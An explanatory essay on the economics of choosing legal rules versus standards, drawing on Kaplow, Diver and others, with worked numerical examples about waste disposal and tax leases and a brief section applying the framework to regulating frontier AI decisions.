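# Rules or standards: the cost of writing law, the cost of applying it, and frontier AI decisions

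## Rules, standards and the two costs

Lawmakers can state what the law requires as a rule or as a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which leaves a court to decide afterward whether a particular driver went too fast for the road and weather. Legal systems use both, and legal writers have long argued over which serves better. Since the 1970s some of them have treated the choice as an economic one, because working out the content of a law costs time and money, whether it is done in advance or anew in each case.

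Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives the fullest version of this analysis. Kaplow argues that rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. The argument is easy to misread, because writers use "rule" and "standard" in many senses and often confuse separate questions.

### When lawmakers settle the content

Kaplow (1997) remarked in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry, that most dictionaries define "rule" and "standard" in terms of each other. The entry distinguishes these two kinds of legal command only by whether they get their content "ex ante or ex post". Lawmakers work out a rule's content before people act, while a judge, jury or official works out a standard's content afterwards, when applying it to a particular case.

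Under this definition, a vaguely worded law can still be a rule. Suppose a statute bans the release of hazardous substances without naming any, but everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of how dangerous each substance is. A factory manager can read the study before releasing a substance. Kaplow counts this law as essentially a rule, since what matters is how much content private parties and judges actually have in advance.

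Nor does the number of factors settle the matter. An example from aviation shows why. In 1983 Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, imagined a regulator who must decide when commercial pilots should stop flying. The regulator has a rough aim: a pilot should retire once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver, then a law professor at Boston University, offered three ways of writing this down:

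- No one may pilot a commercial airplane after a sixtieth birthday.
- No one may pilot a commercial airplane who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- No one may pilot a commercial airplane who falls into any of the disqualifying categories in a set of tables, which combine experience, hours flown, age, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements.

Diver called all three "rules" because he used the word for any formula in which an agency expresses its policy. By Kaplow's definition, the age limit is a very simple rule, the medical tables are a very complex one, and the ban on unreasonable risk is a standard. The standard can also be simple or complex, depending on how officials apply it. An examiner might judge "unreasonable risk" from a pilot's age and last eye test, or might consider everything in the tables and more.

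Kaplow thought that rules can draw finer distinctions than standards do in practice. Commentators commonly assume the opposite because a court applying a standard can, in principle, consider anything. Considering everything would take nearly unlimited resources, so real courts consider less. In an ordinary negligence suit over a modest sum, nobody commissions many expert studies. Tax codes are rules, and they distinguish far more cases than a jury would if asked simply what tax a person ought to pay.

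Given this distinction, an objection to a crude rule may be an argument for a more detailed rule rather than for a standard. A critic can fairly object that the age limit grounds healthy sixty-year-olds, but the medical tables would fix that problem and are still rules. A fair comparison of the two forms holds the level of detail fixed and sets the tables against an examiner who weighs the same measurements case by case.

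Diver examined what a drafter gives up with each wording. He named three qualities, which were transparency (the words have a settled, shared meaning), accessibility (people can apply them to a concrete situation without much effort) and congruence (the outcomes match the policy behind the law). The age limit is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds safe pilots and may leave some dangerous younger ones flying. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but only with a great deal of work. The ban on unreasonable risk repeats the regulator's aim almost word for word, but different examiners will read it differently. These judgments also depend on the audience. Diver observed that if pilots and examiners had all come to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", the age limit and the ban would be equally transparent.

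### Most laws mix the two

Drafters who try to fix a rule or a standard usually end up borrowing from the other. Diver tried softening the age limit with an exception for especially robust pilots, and then had to define "robust". Defining it as "reasonably healthy" reintroduces a standard. A fitness test, such as pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes, is clear but has little to do with flying. A drafter who starts from the standard of "unreasonable risk" can tell examiners to consider age, physical condition, alertness and skill, but this list helps little until someone settles what the terms mean and how much weight each should get.

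Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, therefore treats rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum. Exceptions that people can know beforehand only make a rule more complex, while unpredictable exceptions move it toward a standard. If judges occasionally excuse a driver who broke a 65 mph limit to avoid a collision or to take a sick friend to hospital, the limit is still a rule, though no longer a pure one. If they often excuse drivers on grounds that nobody could have foreseen, the limit becomes close to a requirement of reasonable speed.

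Standards can also become more like rules, through lists of factors and through precedent, an earlier decision that binds later cases. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the court refused to enforce contract clauses that excuse a service provider's negligence where they violate public policy, and it listed six characteristics that bear on the question. The list gives a hospital's lawyer some guidance before drafting a contract, but the court did not fix how much each characteristic counts, so Korobkin places the result nearer the middle but still on the side of standards. Similarly, a duty to provide "habitable" apartments starts as a standard. Once a court treats an earlier ruling as settling that an apartment without heat is uninhabitable, landlords have a rule about heating but still have a standard about leaks and insects.

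The either-or language that follows is a convenience. Kaplow uses it as one too, while describing the difference as a matter of degree.

### Who pays, and when

Promulgation cost is the one-time cost to a legislature or agency of investigating, agreeing on and writing a law's content. Diver divided it into the cost of gathering and analysing information about what a law would do and the cost of reaching agreement. Precise wording tends to raise both. Members of a commission can agree that no pilot should pose an unreasonable risk long before they agree on a maximum blood pressure for pilots. Diver therefore expected legislatures and multi-member agencies to favour open-ended wording, increasingly so as their members' values diverge.

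Application cost is what people pay each time they use the law, and it has two parts. One is advice cost, which the regulated pay to learn how the law treats an act they are considering. Korobkin notes that reading the text costs little under either a rule or a standard, since a lawyer can look up "65 miles per hour" as quickly as "a reasonable speed". Most of the money goes to predicting how a court would apply the text. A manufacturer that wants to put a by-product in a landfill near houses, under a law that permits "reasonable" disposal, may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of the alternatives before guessing what a court would think. Prediction costs less under some standards. If "reasonable" means whatever others in the trade do, the manufacturer probably knows the answer already, and might find a complicated rule harder to follow.

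The other part is enforcement cost, what officials, courts and the parties to a case spend to apply the law to an act. Under a speed limit, the court needs to know the car's speed. Under a standard, it must usually establish a wider range of facts and then decide whether they amount to a violation. Rules also keep disputes out of court, because people go to trial when they disagree about who will win, and a clear rule makes their predictions more alike.

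In Korobkin's summary, the public costs of rules come early and those of standards come late. Kaplow adds an effect on conduct. People who can learn the law cheaply are more likely to follow it. Under a standard, some give up harmless activities for fear of a penalty, and others go ahead with harmful ones because a penalty seems unlikely. The fine distinctions a court draws when it applies a standard do not improve behaviour if the people concerned could not predict them. A full comparison must therefore include the value of advice, meaning how much better off an actor is when it knows what the law requires before acting.

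### From 1974 to 1992

The economic treatment of these questions goes back to *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), by the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner. Diver took from it, loosely by his own account, a division between a law's effect on the behaviour of the people it governs and the cost of running it. He refined this into four kinds of cost and benefit. Two of them, the cost of rulemaking and the cost of applying a rule, are the same as promulgation and application cost. The remaining two concern behaviour. One is the rate of compliance. For example, pilots are less likely to evade an age limit, since anyone can check it. The other is over- and under-inclusiveness, the cost of forbidding what the policy should allow or allowing what it should forbid.

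Diver doubted that these considerations would support any general recommendation. For instance, clear limits invite petitions for exceptions, and hearing the petitions can use up much of the money the limits saved. He thought the right degree of precision depended on who writes the law, who enforces it and who must obey it, and he called generalisations about it "inherently suspect". He tested the approach on four actual agency policies instead.

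Kaplow generalised earlier work by separating two things that Diver had combined under "precision": how detailed a law is and how much of it people can know beforehand. This let him ask what happens when lawmakers change only the timing. In the 1992 article, he also emphasised whether the people subject to a law find it worthwhile to learn what it requires, which lawmakers do not control. Kaplow acknowledged that Ehrlich and Posner, and Diver, had already made several of the points about legal costs and behaviour.

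### The claim, by way of chemicals

Kaplow's example is the regulation of substances that may poison a water supply. Under a rule, an agency publishes a list of substances that nobody may release, and it must first pay for studies of which ones are hazardous and at what level they become unsafe. Under a standard, the agency bans the release of "hazardous substances", and a court decides whether a substance was hazardous after somebody has released it. The agency saves the cost of the studies when it writes the standard.

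For dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, later costs outweigh the saving. Many small businesses handle these fluids, few could work out the environmental effects on their own, and those that tried would duplicate one another's research. Courts would then repeat that work in one enforcement case after another. A single set of studies would replace all of this, and Kaplow would have the agency specify the permitted disposal methods in advance.

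A standard costs less than a rule when hardly anyone uses the substance. To write the rule, the agency would have to anticipate many possible uses and accidents, most of which will never happen, and pay to settle the right answer for each. Under a standard, a court settles only the few cases that do arise.

Society pays the extra cost of a rule once but benefits each time someone consults it, which may be every day or almost never. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), by Eric Posner (not the Posner who wrote with Ehrlich), gives the simplest version of this tradeoff. It assumes that nobody looks up the law before acting. The legislature then compares the one-time cost of promulgating a rule with the cost of a court case multiplied by the number of accidents it expects, and should enact a standard if the rule costs more.

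### Why frontier AI is a hard case

The most capable AI systems, called frontier systems, do not fit this pattern well. Regulators face the same choice between rules and standards with them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a choice between specific rules and high-level principles, such as the principle that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. Such a principle is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because someone must work out later what counted as safe.

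Such a law would govern frontier decisions, meaning choices to train one of these models, use it internally, release it or substantially upgrade it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Few companies can spend that much, so frontier decisions are rare. By the reasoning about rare chemicals, lawmakers should save the effort of writing detailed rules and let courts or regulators judge each decision as it comes.

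But the same Carnegie paper warned that these systems could soon enable large-scale cyberattacks and the malicious development of biological weapons. A court can decide afterwards whether a company acted reasonably in releasing a model that helped someone make a pathogen, but by then people may have died, and the damages may exceed what the company could pay. When one mistake can do that much harm, it may be very valuable for the company to know beforehand what the law requires, even if only one company ever makes the decision.

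That is a reason to settle the law's content early, but not necessarily with a simple rule. Diver argued that where misclassifying a case is very costly, sensible policymakers prefer flexible or intricate formulas to blunt ones. A blunt threshold for AI models, written before anyone understood the next model, could let a dangerous one through and hold back a harmless one. Officials could also review each decision before it happens, as licensing bodies do. Choosing among these options means weighing a small number of decisions against a very large possible loss, which requires numbers.

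## The cost model, worked through with numbers

An appendix to Kaplow's 1992 article expresses the tradeoff between rules and standards in a few formulas. Each gives a break-even number of acts, at which a rule and a standard cost society the same. A standard is cheaper below that number and a rule is cheaper above it. The number depends heavily on whether people subject to the law will pay to find out what it requires, which depends partly on whether the law is a rule or a standard.

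### Three stages

Lawmakers write the law. People then decide whether to buy legal advice and how to act. Courts or officials later apply the law to some of those actions.

Suppose dry cleaners adopt a new process that leaves every firm with one drum of the same residue. Nobody yet knows whether the residue is poisonous, but the probability is 50%. An environmental agency could issue a standard that forbids firms to bury poisonous waste untreated and leaves courts to decide, case by case, whether this residue is poisonous. Or it could issue a rule by commissioning a study and publishing the answer before any firm acts.

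If the standard would cost the agency $0.5m to issue and the rule, including the study, would cost $2.5m, the extra promulgation cost, k, is $2m. Of these costs, only the difference affects the choice between a rule and a standard. If another department had already studied the residue for its own purposes, k would shrink to little more than the cost of publishing the result, and a rule would look better even though nothing about dry cleaning had changed.

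Under the rule, a firm that wants advice pays $5,000 (c_r) for a laboratory to confirm what is in its drum and a lawyer to check the agency's list. Under the standard, it pays $15,000 (c_s), because it also needs a toxicologist and a lawyer's opinion on how a court would take the toxicologist's evidence. The extra advice cost of a standard, c, is $10,000.

Each drum has a 1% chance of leaking. Every leak harms the neighbours and ends in court, so p, the chance of harm, is 1%. A lawsuit costs $50,000 under the rule and $150,000 under the standard, because under the standard the court itself must investigate the residue. The extra enforcement cost, e, is therefore $100,000 per lawsuit, and the expected extra cost per drum, pe, is $1,000. The number of firms is n.

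Kaplow's encyclopedia entry notes that the analysis changes when a licensing authority decides before the applicant acts, because the applicant then gets a definite answer in time under either a rule or a standard. The remaining saving from a rule comes from settling a question once for a whole class of applicants instead of separately for each.

### What advice is worth to a firm

The example has enough detail to calculate the value of advice, written I.

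If the residue is poisonous and a firm buries it untreated, a leak does an extra $10m of damage, which the firm must pay. At a 1% chance of a leak, the expected bill is $100,000. Suppose treatment costs $24,000 and removes the poison but does not make the drum less likely to leak. A firm that doesn't know whether the residue is poisonous, and puts the chance at 50%, will treat it, since the expected bill for leaving it untreated is $50,000. A firm that knows will treat the residue only if it is poisonous, spending $12,000 on average. Advice therefore saves the uninformed firm an average of $12,000, so I = $12,000. The firm would buy advice at $5,000 but not at $15,000.

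If treatment costs $6,000, the same calculation gives I = $3,000, and if treatment costs $40,000, I = $20,000. The value of advice peaks when treatment costs $50,000, where an uninformed firm is indifferent between treating the residue and leaving it untreated. Above that cost, an uninformed firm stops treating the residue, and the value of advice falls. It reaches zero at $100,000, where a firm would not pay for treatment even if it knew the residue was poisonous.

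Kaplow describes the same pattern among people deciding whether to take up an activity that may carry a penalty. Those who would gain little give it up without seeking advice, those who would gain a great deal go ahead without it, and those in between pay for advice. In the example, firms with treatment costs between $10,000 and $90,000 buy advice under the rule, but only those with costs between $30,000 and $70,000 do so under the standard. Advice costs less under the rule, so firms buy it even when their decisions are less close.

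### What the formulas take for granted

The firm's gain of $12,000 is also society's gain only if the firm pays for all the harm it does. A small dry cleaner worth $1m cannot lose $10m. Even if it knew the residue was poisonous, it would face an expected loss of only $10,000 and would not spend $24,000 to avoid it. Advice would be worth nothing to this firm, and a rule would not change its conduct.

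The amount of legal advice people buy also depends on the kind of liability. Using the standard economic model of accidents, Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, found that people buy the socially right amount under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause however careful they were, but too much under a negligence rule. Under negligence, a firm pays for the whole harm if it takes slightly less care than the law requires, and nothing if it takes slightly more. Learning exactly how much care the law requires can therefore save a firm a lot of money while making its neighbours hardly any safer.

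The formulas also assume that courts and officials apply the law as lawmakers meant it. If courts instead tended to excuse poisonous residue whenever the defendant hired a famous expert, firms would pay lawyers to tell them so, and that advice would benefit only the client. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that people buy too much advice of this sort under both strict liability and negligence.

Finally, the agency and the courts reach the same answer about the residue, only at different times. An informed firm therefore acts the same way under a rule as under a standard.

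The formulas below also leave out precedent. Each court investigates the residue afresh, whatever an earlier court decided.

### When nobody buys advice

Advice is worth $3,000 to firms whose treatment costs $6,000. It costs $5,000 under the rule and $15,000 under the standard, so these firms don't buy it, and they all treat the residue whichever law the agency chooses. For them, the two laws differ only in what they cost to write and enforce.

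With n firms there will be np lawsuits on average, and each costs e more under the standard. The standard is cheaper overall when

k > npe

With the example's figures, the standard is cheaper if fewer than 2,000 firms use the process. At 2,000 firms, about 20 lawsuits at an extra $100,000 each would add up to the $2m. If only 500 firms use the process, the agency should issue the standard and let the courts deal with the five or so cases that arise.

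Eric Posner uses a simpler form of this inequality, which compares the cost of a rule with the cost of the expected court cases. It leaves out the cost of writing a standard and the cost of enforcing a rule.

This case fits Diver's observation that agencies with crowded enforcement dockets tended to adopt the clearest rules. Among four agencies whose penalties he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for setting fines. When few people look up a schedule of fines before acting, the saving comes mostly from handling cases faster, as it does for these dry cleaners.

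### When everybody buys advice

Now suppose treatment costs $40,000, so that advice is worth $20,000. Every firm buys it, even at $15,000. Since the firms all learn the same thing under either law, they again act alike, but under the standard each pays $10,000 more to learn it. The extra advice cost joins the extra enforcement cost, and the standard is cheaper when

k > nc + npe

Each firm now costs society $11,000 more under the standard than under the rule, and the break-even number falls to about 182 firms. That many firms would produce fewer than two lawsuits on average, so a rule can be worth writing even for conduct that almost never reaches a court.

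Advice accounts for $10,000 of the $11,000 saving and lawsuits for only $1,000, because every firm buys advice but only one in a hundred ends up in court. The two savings would be equal if a lawsuit cost $1m more under the standard than under the rule, or if one drum in ten leaked.

That imbalance can lead an agency to the wrong choice if it looks mainly at its own budget. Kaplow, citing Diver, mentions that regulators may care more about their own costs than about those of the people they regulate. Suppose 1,000 firms use the process, and the agency counts only the cost of writing and enforcing the law. The rule would add $2m in writing costs and save $1m on lawsuits, so the agency chooses the standard. The firms then spend an extra $10m on advice, and society is $9m worse off than under the rule.

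Under the formula, the usual preference for rules in frequent cases holds only if c is positive, or at least not too negative. Suppose that firms like Korobkin's manufacturer, which already know the customs of the trade, paid $3,000 for advice under the standard and $5,000 under the rule. Then c would be minus $2,000. Even after the $1,000 saving on lawsuits, each firm would cost society $1,000 more under the rule, so the standard would be cheaper however many firms there were.

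### When people buy advice only under a rule

In the remaining, intermediate case, treatment costs $24,000, advice is worth $12,000, and firms will pay $5,000 for it but not $15,000. Eric Posner considers this plausible because advice about a rule usually costs less than advice about a standard.

The choice of law now affects conduct. Under the standard, firms skip advice and treat all their residue, which is a waste if it turns out to be harmless. Under the rule, they pay $5,000 to learn the answer and save an average of $12,000 on treatment. Each firm gains the difference, I − c_r, which is $7,000. If the chance of harm is the same whether or not a firm has advice, the standard is cheaper when

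k > n(I − c_r) + npe

The term in brackets replaces nc because nobody buys advice under the standard, so the rule saves no one a lawyer's bill. The rule leads to better decisions, but firms pay for some advice they would not otherwise have bought. Including the $1,000 saved on lawsuits, the rule is worth $8,000 per firm, and the break-even number is 250.

The full accounts for 250 firms confirm this. The figures for treatment and lawsuits are averages because nobody knows in advance whether the residue is poisonous or which drums will leak.

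| Cost for 250 firms | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $2.5m | $0.5m |
| Advice | $1.25m | none |
| Treating residue | $3m | $6m |
| Lawsuits | $0.125m | $0.375m |
| Total | $6.875m | $6.875m |

Firms spend $1.25m on lawyers and laboratories under the rule and nothing under the standard, but the rule halves the much larger bill for treatment. A comparison of compliance spending alone would miss that saving and favor the standard. Kaplow makes the same point about detailed laws in general. High compliance spending may mean that many people face choices where the right answer depends on the facts and find those facts worth learning, while low spending may mean that everyone ignores the law.

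Advice can change the chance of harm. A firm that learns its waste is dangerous may seal its drums better. A firm that gave up a process for fear of penalties may learn that the process is lawful and resume it, and some of the firms that resume will have accidents. Lawsuits then come from uninformed firms under the standard and from informed firms under the rule, so the calculation must use the full cost of a lawsuit under each, not just the difference. If p_u is the chance of harm without advice and p_i the chance with it, npe becomes n(p_u × e_s − p_i × e_r), where e_s and e_r are the full costs of a lawsuit under the standard and under the rule.

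This makes little difference in the example. If advice halved the chance of a leak to 0.5%, the saving on lawsuits per firm would rise from $1,000 to $1,250, and the break-even number would fall from 250 to about 242. If advice doubled the chance to 2%, the saving would drop to $500 and the break-even number would rise to about 267. The correction would be larger if lawsuits were common or very expensive.

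### The three cases together

| Value of advice, I | Who buys advice | Saving per firm from a rule | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Nobody | $1,000 | 2,000 |
| $12,000 | Firms under the rule only | $8,000 | 250 |
| $20,000 | Firms under either law | $11,000 | about 182 |

The three formulas give the same saving at each boundary. When advice is worth less than $5,000, the rule saves only the $1,000 in enforcement costs. Between $5,000 and $15,000, the saving rises by a dollar for each extra dollar that advice is worth. Above $15,000, the saving stays at $11,000 because firms would buy advice under the standard anyway.

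In this model, the more a firm gains from knowing the law, the stronger the case for a rule, but only up to the price of advice under a standard. Advice worth $20m to each firm would give the same break-even number as advice worth $20,000, as long as a firm could still get a reliable answer for $15,000 and would pay in full for any harm it did. Both conditions are in doubt when the harm could be very large.

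In real populations, some people never look up the law, others look up rules but not standards, and a few look up either. Eric Posner explains that the choice between a rule and a standard then depends on the size of each group and what its members gain. Suppose advice is worth $3,000 to 60% of the dry cleaners, $12,000 to 30% and $20,000 to the remaining 10%. A rule then saves an average of $4,100 per firm and breaks even at about 488 firms. The 60% who ignore the rule account for only $600 of that average, and the 40% who read it account for the rest.

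A legislature that misjudges these groups can easily pick the wrong form. With 500 firms, a standard is cheaper by $1.5m if nobody buys advice, but a rule is cheaper by $3.5m if everybody does. Lawmakers therefore need to know what a mistake costs the firms and what lawyers charge, as well as how many firms there are and how often their drums leak. Eric Posner doubts that a legislature could gather all the necessary figures without learning enough to write the rule.

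### How much effort to spend on the content

So far the example has assumed that both the agency and the courts reach equally good answers. Kaplow then drops that assumption, because the agency and the courts also choose how much effort to put into an answer. A rule for frequent conduct is worth getting right because it guides many decisions, while a ruling that affects only one case is not worth much investigation unless it will set a precedent.

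A second invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the agency uses a study of the residue to decide how much treatment to require, and any error causes losses for firms and neighbours. Those losses are inversely proportional to spending on the study, so they are $1,000 per firm after a $1m study and $500 after a $2m study. The agency wants to minimise the total of study costs and losses from error.

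- For 10 firms, the best study costs $100,000 and leaves a loss of $10,000 for each firm.
- For 1,000 firms, it costs $1m and leaves a loss of $1,000 for each.
- For 100,000 firms, it costs $10m and leaves a loss of $100 for each.

Under this assumption, the best amount to spend grows with the square root of the number of firms. A court that weighed the same costs for a single firm would spend about $32,000 and leave a loss of about the same size. The rule for 1,000 firms therefore fits its purpose far better than the court's ruling would, even though the court looks at the individual case. Lawmakers often spent little to write the rules that turn out blunt, and for frequent conduct they had good reason to spend more.

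A more general version of the argument comes from the economist Vincy Fon and the legal scholar Francesco Parisi. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, treat the making of law as a kind of production with a fixed cost and a running cost. Writing a more specific law raises the fixed cost. It also makes the law more valuable each time someone uses it, since people can understand it more easily, and it makes each court decision cheaper. Lawmakers should therefore keep adding detail until the cost of writing a little more equals the gain from that detail in each use, multiplied by the number of uses. In symbols, with s for the level of detail, N for the number of uses, V for the value of the law in each use, C for the cost of each court decision and F for the cost of writing the law, the best s satisfies

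N × (rise in V − rise in C) = rise in F

where each rise is the change that comes from a small increase in s. Court costs fall as detail increases, so the rise in C is a negative number, and subtracting it adds to the gain. A larger N increases the left-hand side and does nothing to the right, so the best level of detail goes up. Fon and Parisi place rules and standards at opposite ends of one scale of precision, where Kaplow separates detail from timing. Their result bears on the amount of detail. By itself it does not prove that lawmakers should supply the detail in advance.

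A more detailed rule can also deter people from learning it. The firms that value advice at $12,000 buy it under the rule for $5,000. If the agency refined the rule until advice cost $13,000, without making the advice more valuable, none of them would buy it. They would go back to treating everything, and the saving from having a rule would drop from $8,000 per firm to $1,000. Kaplow (1995) analyses this problem in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*. More complex rules control behaviour better because they separate acts with different consequences, but they cost more to learn and apply, and some people decide not to learn them.

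Lawmakers need not keep a rule simple enough for everyone it covers. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules on the routes that vehicles carrying hazardous substances may take. Most drivers rarely or never carry such substances, and they ignore the rules. Drivers who carry them regularly find the routes worth learning. They spend heavily to learn them, but society gains more from their safer journeys than they spend.

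## How often conduct recurs and how alike the cases are

The formulas for the dry cleaners multiply the saving from a rule by n, the number of firms. Counting the firms was easy because every drum held the same residue and one study covered them all. Most conduct varies more, so lawmakers have to decide which acts to count together before they can compare n with a break-even number.

### Which acts to count

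Kaplow treats acts as the same type when they share the features that call for the same legal treatment, and he defines frequency as the number of acts of one type. A law can therefore cover a great deal of conduct even if few types of act recur.

Income tax and negligence law both apply to millions of acts a year, but the tax cases are much more alike. Americans file well over 100 million individual tax returns annually, and most raise the same few questions about wages, interest and children, so one answer serves millions of families. Negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, reaches nearly everything a person might do carelessly. A ruling on a roofer who left a ladder against a school wall is of little use in a case about a hotel that kept a goat in its lobby. According to Kaplow's encyclopedia entry, some negligence disputes arise from situations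 that were unlikely ever to occur. A legislature would have to foresee those situations to write rules for them in advance.

Negligence law and tax law each mix rules and standards. Much of the repetition in negligence law comes from driving, which legislatures have covered with speed limits, signals and right-of-way rules. The American tax code lets a business deduct its "ordinary and necessary" expenses, which is a standard. Temple Law School's *Tax is Not All Rules*, which describes joint work by a tax scholar and a scholar of jurisprudence, argues that many tax provisions that sound like rules are really standards. Lawmakers therefore have to count how often each type of act within a law recurs.

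Court records are a poor guide to how often conduct recurs. Kaplow gives three reasons why a common activity may produce few judgments: it may seldom cause harm, the harm may go undetected, or the parties may settle. Suppose 20,000 firms each bury a drum and 1% of the drums leak. Neighbours trace half of the 200 leaks to their source, and insurers settle 95 of the resulting 100 claims, so courts decide five cases. An agency that looked only at judgments would think the conduct rare, although 20,000 firms had needed to know the law.

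Whether two acts are alike depends on the purpose of the law. If two drums are otherwise identical, a difference in colour doesn't matter, but a difference in their distance from a well does. In Diver's example of water pollution, the same quantity of a pollutant does more harm in some streams than in others, and some industries have to spend more to prevent it.

Suppose 200 factories discharge the same waste. Half are on a river that supplies drinking water, where each does $50,000 of harm. The others are on a tidal estuary, where each does $2,000. Treatment costs any factory $20,000 and removes the harm. If the law requires all 200 to treat their waste, each estuary factory spends $18,000 more than the harm it prevents, a total loss of $1.8m. If the law requires no treatment, the river factories do $5m of harm that $2m of treatment would have prevented, a loss of $3m. A separate provision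 for the estuary is worth writing if it costs less than $1.8m. With only five factories on the estuary, the provision would have to cost less than $90,000, and an agency might reasonably make them treat their waste like everyone else.

Lawmakers can always make a rule cover more cases by grouping unlike acts together, but the rule then fits those acts less well. Fon and Parisi expect the loss from this poor fit to grow as conduct becomes more varied. They also report that Ehrlich and Posner predicted in 1974 that rules would be more common where conduct is uniform.

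The same conduct can raise one legal question often and another rarely. Everyone subject to a safety regulation needs to know what it forbids, but only officials who have already found a violation need to set a penalty. Penalties also call for finer distinctions, because two firms that commit the same violation may have gained very different amounts from it or had very different chances of getting caught. Diver therefore expected agencies to write precise prohibitions and looser penalty standards. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, with its huge caseload, was an exception.

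Diver expected licensing to follow a similar pattern. An agency that licenses motorists makes many small decisions, so he expected it to use clear tests. An agency that admits new competitors to a market decides a few large, complicated cases and may have to choose the best of several applicants, so he expected its criteria to be vaguer.

### A hundred possible acts

Kaplow's 1992 article contains an example that distinguishes the number of acts from their variety. Lawmakers can foresee 100 possible acts, each with a 10% chance of happening, so they expect about ten to happen.

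If all 100 acts call for the same treatment, a rule requires one decision. Under a standard, courts make about ten decisions, one for each act that occurs, and give the same answer every time. If all 100 acts call for different treatment, a rule requires 100 decisions, about 90 of them for acts that never happen, while a standard still requires about ten.

Most real conduct falls somewhere between these extremes. With ten types of ten acts each, the rule and the standard both take ten decisions, because each type comes up for decision once on average. With five types of 20 acts each, the rule takes five decisions and the standard ten. If a decision takes the same work whoever makes it, a rule saves work when the average type comes up for decision more than once.

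This arithmetic leaves out what people pay for legal advice, which usually adds to the case for a rule.

Kaplow allowed for an exception, in which one investigation answers all 100 questions cheaply. Suppose the acts are disposals of 100 different solvents, and a separate study of any one of them costs $100,000. Studying them all would cost $10m, while courts would spend about $1m on the ten that come up. But if the danger depends mainly on how long a solvent lasts in groundwater, the agency could spend $600,000 to establish that relationship and $2,000 to test each solvent. The rule would then cost $800,000, less than the courts would spend, even though the solvents are as varied as before and 90 of the answers still go unused. A tax schedule is similar, since one decision about rates settles the tax on every possible income.

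Variety can even strengthen the case for detail. In Fon and Parisi's model, more complicated conduct raises the cost of writing each further detail, but it also increases what that detail saves a court each time the law is used. Their assumptions therefore imply that complexity favours more detail when people use the law often enough, and less when they seldom use it. That may help to explain why tax codes are so long even though taxpayers' circumstances differ so much.

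### "Even a dozen times"

Kaplow remarked that if a type of act arises "even a dozen times", that may justify deciding in advance how the law should treat it. A dozen seems very low compared with the dry cleaners, where a rule needed at least 182 firms to break even.

The difference comes from how much each party would have spent without the rule. Twelve dry cleaners would have saved at most $132,000 between them, far less than the extra $2m that the rule cost, because a dry cleaner with one drum buys a $15,000 opinion and would never commission a $2m study. But if 12 cities each planned the same kind of waste incinerator, and each would pay $500,000 for its own study of the health risks, they would spend $6m in total. A national study could cost several times as much as a single city's and still save money. A dozen cases, Kaplow's number, are enough to justify a rule when the people affected,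 or the courts, would otherwise investigate almost as thoroughly as the lawmaker.

Fon and Parisi advise using a standard when an issue rarely arises and its circumstances vary. The usual advice, that rare conduct calls for a standard, leaves out the second condition. Twelve incinerators in a decade are rare, but they all raise the same question, so they meet only the first condition.

The shortened advice also confuses acts that happen only a few times with acts that may never happen. A country with a single nuclear power station will close it only once, but the closure is certain. It requires one decision under either a rule or a standard, so settling the question early wastes nothing. The 100 acts were expensive to settle in advance because about 90 of them would never happen. If an inquiry costs $1m and the act has a 10% chance of happening, a standard costs the courts $100,000 on average.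 Settling the question early is then worthwhile only if the improvement in people's conduct and the savings in their legal fees are worth the other $900,000. That difference disappears if the act is certain to happen.

### When the law changes the count

Lawmakers have to estimate n before they choose between a rule and a standard, and Posner points out that this is hard. The expected number of accidents depends on how many people take part in an activity and how careful they are. Their care depends on what precautions cost and how dangerous they think the activity is. The law can also change the number, because people who know exactly where the legal line is can stay just outside it.

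Suppose a statute taxes gains from selling buildings at 20% and defines a sale as a transfer of title. A 99-year lease, with all the rent paid on the first day, gives the occupant nearly everything a buyer would get. Only five owners a year grant such leases, for reasons unrelated to tax, so the drafters sensibly ignore them. But an owner who uses a lease in place of a sale pays no tax on the gain. If the lease costs an extra $15,000 in legal fees, it saves money on any gain above $75,000.

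If 3,000 of the country's sellers each year have gains above that amount, the number of long leases could rise from five to 3,005. If those gains average $300,000, the government loses $180m a year in tax, which it must raise from other people. The sellers also spend $45m on leases they would not otherwise have wanted.

David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that tax rules grow more complicated than standards would need to be. In most fields, a rule can get an unusual case wrong without much harm, because the case is rare. Taxpayers, though, look for the cases that a rule gets wrong and restructure their affairs to fit them, so an uncommon transaction becomes a common one. If Congress taxed leases of 50 years or more, for example, owners would begin to grant leases of 49. Legislators then have to write a rule for that transaction,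 which gives advisers another boundary to work around. Weisbach favoured anti-abuse provisions, which let officials and courts disregard a transaction that complies with the words of the tax law but defeats its purpose.

In the formulas for the dry cleaners, n is the same under a rule and a standard, but the number of long leases depends on which one the law uses. If the statute taxed any transfer that amounts in substance to a sale, owners could not count on escaping the tax by leasing, and the number of leases would stay near five. A drafter who relies on past records will see only those five and will underestimate how many leases a tax on transfers of title would produce. A drafter who later sees 3,005 leases will conclude that such frequent conduct needs a rule, although the tax on transfers of title made it frequent.

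The same thing can happen with chemicals. An agency may list the common dangerous solvents and leave out others because hardly anyone uses them. Firms that switch to an unlisted solvent may choose a safer one, as the agency intended, or one that nobody has studied. The agency can reduce this risk by also banning hazardous substances in general, so that a firm that switches still has to consider whether a court would find the new solvent hazardous.

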